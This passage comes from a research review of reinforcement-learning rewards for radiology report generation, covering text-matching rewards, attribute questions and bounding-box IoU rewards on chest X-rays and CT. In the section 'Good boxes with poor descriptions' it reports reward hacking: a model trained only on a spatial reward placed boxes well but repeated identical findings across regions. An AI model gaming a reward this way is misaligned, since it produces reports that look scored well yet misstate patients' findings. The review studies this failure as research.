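| Anatomy-aware reward | 37.8 | 39.1 | 70.2 | 65.8 |

Training on RadGraph lowered location accuracy by almost 11 points, even though RadGraph scores depend on location words. The SFT model mentioned only about one in eight abnormalities, so the additional ones reported after RadGraph training may have been harder to locate. However, training with the language-model judge or the anatomy-aware reward raised recall much further without lowering location accuracy, so this doesn't fully explain the drop.

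Using ROUGE as the reward also lowered location accuracy. The same happened when Lin and colleagues replaced GRPO with three other reinforcement learning algorithms, with location accuracy ending between 58.2 and 65.3. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. In Astra, a text-overlap reward instead improved the Landmark score, but that score measures location differently. It counts matching location words in a region, so reporting more findings can raise it even if some words belong to the wrong finding.

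The anatomy-aware reward gave the best attribute accuracy, although it doesn't score size or density. Attribute accuracy rose under every reward in the table, which suggests that what a reward leaves out doesn't always get worse. The model uses the same parameters for findings and attributes, and here learning to recognize abnormalities seems to have helped it describe them. The starting model was weak, which probably left more room for this benefit.

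A version that penalized false findings more than missed ones had the highest location accuracy, 71.6, but it reported fewer abnormalities, with a recall of 31.1. A model that reports only the findings it detects clearly may also locate them more accurately.

Radiologists and a consistency audit together accepted 98.6% of CABS's decompositions. A separate test scored original reports against themselves, and fewer than 0.8% differed by two or more abnormalities. These checks support CABS's extraction of facts from well-written reports, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably it matches a vague or oddly phrased location in a generated report with the reference.

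Lin and colleagues also applied their method to chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The F1 for abnormalities rose from 28.6 after SFT to 70.8 with their method, compared with 45.3 for a ROUGE reward and 52.7 for a language-model judge. They report only precision, recall and F1 for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the method made the stated locations more accurate.

### Rewarding questions about attributes

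*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not reward the report's wording. In its system, a small language model chooses questions about the scan, a vision model called Rad-VL-JEPA answers them, and a separate language model edits the report. Reinforcement learning changes only the model that chooses the questions.

The system's first draft is the most similar report it can find from another patient. Any side or size in that draft describes the other patient's disease, so the system has to check attributes as well as findings. It can ask up to 12 questions about findings and 12 about attributes, such as where a nodule is.

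For a question $q$ about an attribute, the reward is

$$v_A(q) = \alpha\,[\text{draft errs on } q] + \Delta_q$$

where the bracket is 1 if the draft is wrong and 0 if it isn't, and $\Delta_q$ is the score of the vision model's answer minus the score of the draft. A language model scores both against the reference. Suppose it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the draft has the nodule in the wrong lobe and the vision model names the right one, the question earns $1+\alpha$. If both are wrong, it earns $\alpha$, because asking was still sensible. If the draft was right and the new answer is wrong, it earns $-1$.

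Questions about findings work similarly, with higher weights for rare ones. The final reward is

$$R = \lambda F + (1-\lambda) A$$

where $F$ and $A$ are the totals for findings and attributes, each divided by the most that the case allows. This division prevents a scan with many possible finding corrections from drowning out the attributes.

This design makes errors such as a wrong lobe easier to trace, because a developer can see whether the system failed to ask, got a wrong answer or edited the text badly. But a correct answer reaches the reader only if the editor puts it in the report, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the editor does so. Wang and colleagues instruct the editor to use attribute answers only for findings that other evidence supports.

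The vision model can still introduce a false detail, because it answers an attribute question with the best match from a list of training-data answers, such as "left lower lobe", however poor that match is. On a test of CT attributes, a language-model judge gave it 67.7%, compared with 54.3% for the best of three other models. That result came from supervised training, so it isn't evidence that the reward works.

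### Rewards that sound similar

RadHiera uses a "severity-aware" reward, but "severity" here means how dangerous a diagnosis is. The reward penalizes missing a dangerous diagnosis more than missing a harmless one. It doesn't score the grade of a finding, so it gives no incentive to distinguish a small effusion from a large one.

DobicVLM's reward includes a checklist of anatomical structures, and a report earns credit for naming them even if it describes them incorrectly. A report that describes the left lung as clear when it contains a consolidation could still earn credit for mentioning the lung. Such a checklist may produce reports that cover more of the chest, but it can't teach a model where a finding is.

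## Have rewards that check location in the image been tried?

Rewards that check location have been tried, mainly on chest X-rays. The model marks a region of the image with a box, and the reward measures how well that box overlaps an annotated one. In two 2026 studies, such a reward raised the usual report scores when the researchers combined it with rewards for the text. Apparently nobody has counted how often the resulting reports give the correct side or location.

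### Measuring the overlap of two boxes

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Suppose the annotated box is 20 units wide and 30 high, which gives it an area of 600.

| Predicted box | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |
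| same size, 5 units too far to one side | 450 | 750 | 0.60 |
| same size, 12 units too far to one side | 240 | 960 | 0.25 |
| covers the annotated box but is twice as tall | 600 | 1,200 | 0.50 |
| same size, in the other lung | 0 | 1,200 | 0.00 |

A box in the wrong lung scores zero, while a box in the right place that is too large gets partial credit. This ranking makes more sense than that of RadGraph rewards, which can score a vague location below a wrong one.

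The simplest way to use IoU is to score boxes separately from the report. Gundersen and colleagues tested RadVLM's boxes as a separate task, counting a box as correct if its IoU with a reference box exceeded 0.5. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) rewarded their model's boxes for overlap and correct number, but rewarded its reports with BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GREEN. Training on boxes might still improve the reports, because both tasks use the same parameters. But the box reward doesn't penalize a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side.

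### Tying a description to its region

In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) trained a model to write a trace before the report. The trace lists anatomical regions, each with a bounding box and a short description of what is there. The reference boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in MIMIC-CXR reports to regions of the image.

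They trained Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages: SFT on 120,000 images with reports, further SFT on 13,000 examples with traces, and GRPO on 74,000 examples. A trace in the wrong format earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward for the trace is

$$R = R_{\text{spatial}} + \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{IoU} > 0.25]\;R_{\text{factual}}$$

The spatial reward is the average IoU over the reference regions. A program matches regions by name, so a region that the model leaves out scores zero, and so does a box labeled "left lung" that lies over the right lung. The factual reward is the RadGraph F1 between the model's description of a region and the reference description, and it counts only if the region's IoU is above 0.25. For example, a region with an IoU of 0.6 and a description that scores 0.5 would contribute 1.1. If the IoU were 0.2, the region would contribute 0.2, whatever its description scored.

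Comparing descriptions region by region can catch swapped sides that a RadGraph score for the whole report may miss. If the model swaps the sides of a right effusion and a left atelectasis, the program compares "effusion" with "atelectasis" in each lung, and the words don't match.

This training improved the reports. RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 16.9 after the first stage, 20.4 after the second and 27.9 after GRPO. RadGraph F1 is similar to what the training optimized, but BLEU-2, METEOR and BERTScore also ended higher than after the first stage.

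Musinguzi and colleagues also rewarded the final report. Rewarding only the report gave a RadGraph F1 of 21.0, compared with 23.2 for only the trace and 27.9 for both. The model rewarded only for its traces tended to write "There is a left pleural effusion" and "There is a right pleural effusion" as separate sentences, where radiologists would write "bilateral". Both sides were correct, but the wording no longer matched the reference. Some of the gain from rewarding the report may therefore come from better phrasing rather than more accurate sides.

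### Good boxes with poor descriptions

With only the spatial reward, the model placed its boxes correctly but wrote identical findings for different regions. Musinguzi and colleagues call this reward hacking, since localization improved but the descriptions didn't become more accurate. The spatial reward doesn't depend on the descriptions, so it didn't penalize the model for repeating them. If the repeated finding were "small pleural effusion", the trace would report effusions on both sides for a patient with an effusion on only one.

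When they kept only the factual reward, they report the opposite failure, in which the model attached correct findings to the wrong regions. The next table gives their results on validation images after training with a quarter of the data.

| Rewards for the trace | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.36 | 24.74 | 21.18 | 28.85 | 55.22 |
| Factual only | 4.69 | 25.17 | 20.27 | 26.87 | 54.27 |
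| Spatial only | 6.63 | 25.27 | 20.68 | 28.46 | 52.30 |
| Both | 7.89 | 27.12 | 23.73 | 32.25 | 55.25 |

Removing the spatial reward gave the lowest score on three of the five measures. Musinguzi and colleagues conclude that factual feedback alone can reinforce wrong links between regions and text. They also describe the spatial-only version as competitive with the full reward and infer that the spatial reward contributes most. That reading is generous, because the spatial-only model trails the full version by three points on RadGraph F1 and does worse on three measures than the model with neither reward. The table is much stronger evidence for combining the two rewards than for relying on boxes alone.

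The factual-only row is also hard to interpret, because Musinguzi and colleagues report the same five figures for a threshold of zero in a separate test of the IoU threshold. According to their formula, the zero-threshold version should still include the spatial reward, so the two rows should come from different models. It is therefore unclear whether the poor result came from dropping the spatial reward or from giving factual credit regardless of the box.

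The threshold test suggests that the requirement needs to be lenient. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered RadGraph F1 from 23.73 to 20.21, which Musinguzi and colleagues attribute to too few regions receiving factual credit early in training. But a lenient requirement allows large errors. A box of the correct size can miss almost 60% of the region and still pass, as the first table shows.

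### Inspecting a region before describing it

In Musinguzi and colleagues' system, a box is only a set of coordinates in the text. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIVE, a model that uses boxes to inspect the image. When ARIVE writes a box, a program crops that region from the X-ray, encodes the crop and adds it to the model's input. ARIVE then continues reasoning and writes the report after inspecting as many regions as it chooses.

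To create training examples, a language model rewrote 159,416 MIMIC-CXR reports as step-by-step reasoning and inserted boxes from Chest ImaGenome for up to 29 kinds of region. After SFT on these examples, Huang and colleagues used GRPO with four rewards:

- a box reward, based on IoU
- a label reward for the reasoning, which is the F1 over 14 findings from a version of CheXbert adapted to such text
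- the same kind of label reward for the final report
- a RadGraph reward for the final report, which averages the entity-only, flagged and full-relation scores.

They standardized each of the four rewards within the group of sampled reports and then averaged them, giving each equal weight. Only the RadGraph reward directly scores words for side, location and severity in the final report.

The box reward is

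$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{IoU}_c}{\sum_c w_c} - 0.05\,\max(0,\ P - G)$$

where $c$ runs over the regions in the target reasoning, $G$ is their number and $P$ is the number of regions that the model selected. If the target includes the left costophrenic angle and the model selects the right one instead, the IoU for the left is zero, the same as if it had selected neither. The second term discourages the model from boxing everything, but it doesn't make a wrong region cost more than a missing one unless the model exceeds the target number.

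The weight $w_c$ is proportional to the region's frequency raised to the power −0.25, so rarer regions get more weight. The right lung has 152,734 boxes in the training data and the right upper lung zone has 4,757, so the upper zone gets about 2.4 times the weight. The label rewards use a power of −0.5, which gives pneumothorax about 2.8 times the weight of atelectasis. Without this weighting, the average F1 over the 14 findings in the report fell from 0.444 to 0.400 on a small hand-annotated test set, while the F1 that pools all findings stayed at 0.505. The weighting seems to have helped mainly with rarer findings.

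The training boxes have a more troubling imbalance between sides. They include 88,237 right costophrenic angles but 28,197 left ones, whereas the hand-annotated MIMIC-CXR subset has 353 right and 314 left. One likely cause is the instruction to keep only one box where several would be adjacent, which would often drop one side from a sentence about both. The box reward may therefore teach the model to inspect the right side more often, whatever the patient's disease.

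### What each reward contributed

Huang and colleagues removed the rewards one at a time on MIMIC-ABN, a subset of MIMIC-CXR whose reports describe only abnormalities. They computed IoU and the label score for the reasoning on 142 hand-annotated images, and the two report scores on the full test set of 432.

| Training | Average IoU | Label F1, reasoning | Label F1, report | RadGraph F1, report |
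|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with boxes | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.188 |
| All four rewards | 0.474 | 0.513 | 0.545 | 0.207 |
| No box reward | 0.455 | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.196 |
| No label reward for reasoning | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.539 | 0.211 |
| No label reward for report | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.212 |
| No RadGraph reward | 0.477 | 0.502 | 0.542 | 0.200 |

Adding all four rewards did not change the IoU from its value after SFT. Without the box reward, IoU fell, so on these images the box reward mainly kept the other rewards from making the boxes worse. On a larger set of 636 MIMIC-CXR images, reinforcement learning improved the boxes. The F1 for selecting the right upper lung zone rose from 0.083 to 0.226, which is still low.

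Removing the box reward lowered the report's RadGraph F1 more than removing the RadGraph reward did. This is the most encouraging sign that training with boxes improves how reports describe location. However, the gain could also come from better descriptions of findings, and the differences are small. The full version's 95% confidence interval, 0.192 to 0.222, includes every other reinforcement learning result for RadGraph F1.

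The label reward for the report had the opposite effect. Removing it improved the boxes and RadGraph F1, but the report's label F1 fell further than in any other row. Huang and colleagues conclude that better localization doesn't ensure more accurate findings in the report. The result also fits a possible trade-off between naming findings and giving their details, although a change of 0.005 in RadGraph F1 is weak evidence for that.

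### From the box to the final word

A box leads to a correct word in the report only if the model describes the boxed region correctly and then carries that description into the report. Huang and colleagues tested the second step by using a language model to compare 597 claims in ARIVE's reports with ARIVE's reasoning. The reasoning fully supported 95.8% of the claims, and only one claim differed from it in location. This is good evidence that ARIVE copies its conclusions into the report faithfully, including any wrong side given in the reasoning.

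The first step is less certain. A radiologist graded the reasoning for 100 images and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to 99% of it for factual correctness, but to only 81% for accurate localization. The radiologist blamed the lower grades partly on crops that cut off parts of the left lung and heart. The grades cover the reasoning and its boxes, not the side and location words in the final report.

ARIVE can still omit details, as one of the published reports shows. The radiologist described a "mildly enlarged" heart and opacities at the "lung bases". ARIVE's report described the heart as "enlarged", without the severity, and included an opacity only at the right base. It correctly included small effusions on both sides. ARIVE also receives the patient's previous X-ray and report when they are available, so a correct side may come from those rather than from the current X-ray.

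The boxes may be more useful to a person checking the report. When the radiologist reviewed 100 ARIVE reports alongside the X-rays, 8 appeared to include false findings or omit real ones. Two weeks later, with the reasoning and boxes also available, the radiologist identified 11 such reports, and the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The radiologist might have found more errors the second time simply because they had seen the images before.

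### Does training improve the image features?

A model can't report a small effusion as small if its image encoder produces nearly the same features for small and large ones. *Beyond Language Optimization* (Zuo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises the related objection that rewards scoring only the report penalize a wrong description but don't directly require better features for the part of the image concerned.

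They tested this by training Qwen3-VL with SFT and then GRPO. GRPO made the reports more accurate, but the result was nearly the same whether or not the image encoder could change during training. They then swapped the image encoders of the SFT and GRPO models. CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 barely changed for either model, so almost all the improvement must have come from the language side.

They also examined 178 findings in 100 test images. GRPO corrected 44 that the SFT model got wrong and introduced errors in 20 others. For over 70% of the corrected findings, maps showing which parts of the image influenced the report looked much the same in the diseased region before and after GRPO. These maps show only roughly what a model uses, so the encoder exchange is the more convincing test.

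The experiments concern whether a finding is present, so applying their results to attributes is a conjecture. The objection is probably weaker for side than for severity, because an encoder usually preserves the position of each part of the image, and a language model could learn to use that information better. Distinguishing a small effusion from a moderate one may require finer features that the encoder never learned.

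A box reward doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Huang and colleagues updated only ARIVE's language model during reinforcement learning, so the box reward could teach it where to look and how to describe a crop, but couldn't improve the features the encoder extracts from the crop.

Zuo and colleagues instead trained a copy of the encoder on questions about whether a given region contained one of four abnormalities. They transferred its features to the original model only where this helped the model answer correctly. With MedGemma, another medical image-and-text model, CheXbert F1 rose from 60.4 to 63.0. Reinforcement learning on reports had left the model unable to identify a single case of consolidation correctly, and the F1 for that finding rose from 0 to 37. Similar questions about side or severity might make reports more accurate on those details, but Zuo and colleagues didn't try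 them.

### What a box can teach about each attribute

Box rewards are best suited to teaching side. The left and right lungs hardly overlap, and matching boxes by name teaches the model which part of the image "left" refers to. But the boxes in both studies outline anatomy, not disease. Since the lungs are in roughly the same place on most chest X-rays, a model can get a good IoU for both lungs without identifying which one is diseased. It learns the side of the disease only if the reward also depends on which region it assigns the finding to, as Musinguzi and colleagues' factual reward does.

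Location within a lung can be checked the same way if there are enough annotated regions. In ARIVE's training data, the upper and middle lung zones and the tips of the lungs together make up only about 2.8% of the boxes. A box on a frontal X-ray also can't fully separate lobes that lie in front of one another.

These boxes don't show how severe most findings are. The box for the left costophrenic angle covers the same area whether the effusion there is small or large. A box around the effusion itself would reflect its extent, but someone would have to draw such boxes and define a rule for converting their size into "small" or "moderate".

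An enlarged heart is a partial exception, because doctors compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest. On an X-ray taken from back to front, the heart counts as enlarged if this ratio is at least 0.50. But a heart box can have a high IoU and still put the ratio on the wrong side of this threshold. If the true ratio is 0.56 and the model draws a box of the correct height but only 0.49 of the chest's width, the IoU can be as high as 0.875, although the measurement indicates a normal heart.

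Measuring the ratio directly avoids this problem. Ranjit and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a model not trained for the task, programs that outline the heart and lungs, measure them and apply the threshold. Across five conditions that depend on such measurements, average F1 was 43.6 points higher than for models that relied on the image alone. The programs run only when the model reads an image and were not used in any reward. They return only "normal" or "abnormal", so a reward for severity would need further thresholds for "mild" and "severe".

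Box rewards also need region annotations, and Musinguzi and colleagues acknowledge that comparable ones don't exist for many other kinds of scan. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids reference boxes during reinforcement learning, although its earlier training stages use Chest ImaGenome. Its reward uses BiomedCLIP, a model that compares medical images with text, to score how well the region the report generator chose to re-examine matches the sentence it wrote about that region. The average score for random boxes of the same size is then subtracted. If the chosen region scores 0.42 and the random boxes average 0.35, the reward is 0.07.

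This reward could encourage the model to attend to relevant parts of the image, but it may be a poor test of whether the report names the correct side. BiomedCLIP receives only the crop, and a crop of the left costophrenic angle looks much like a mirror image of the right, so the score might hardly change if the sentence named the wrong side.

Neither Musinguzi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues scored side or location separately in the final text. The closest measure in either study is GREEN, an overall score that doesn't isolate location errors. It rose from 0.320 to 0.360 when Huang and colleagues added their four rewards on MIMIC-CXR. Lin and colleagues did score location in the text of CT reports, but their rewards compared texts rather than boxes. Running RadMatch on reports from ARIVE trained with and without the box reward would show whether that reward reduces the number of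 wrong or missing sides.
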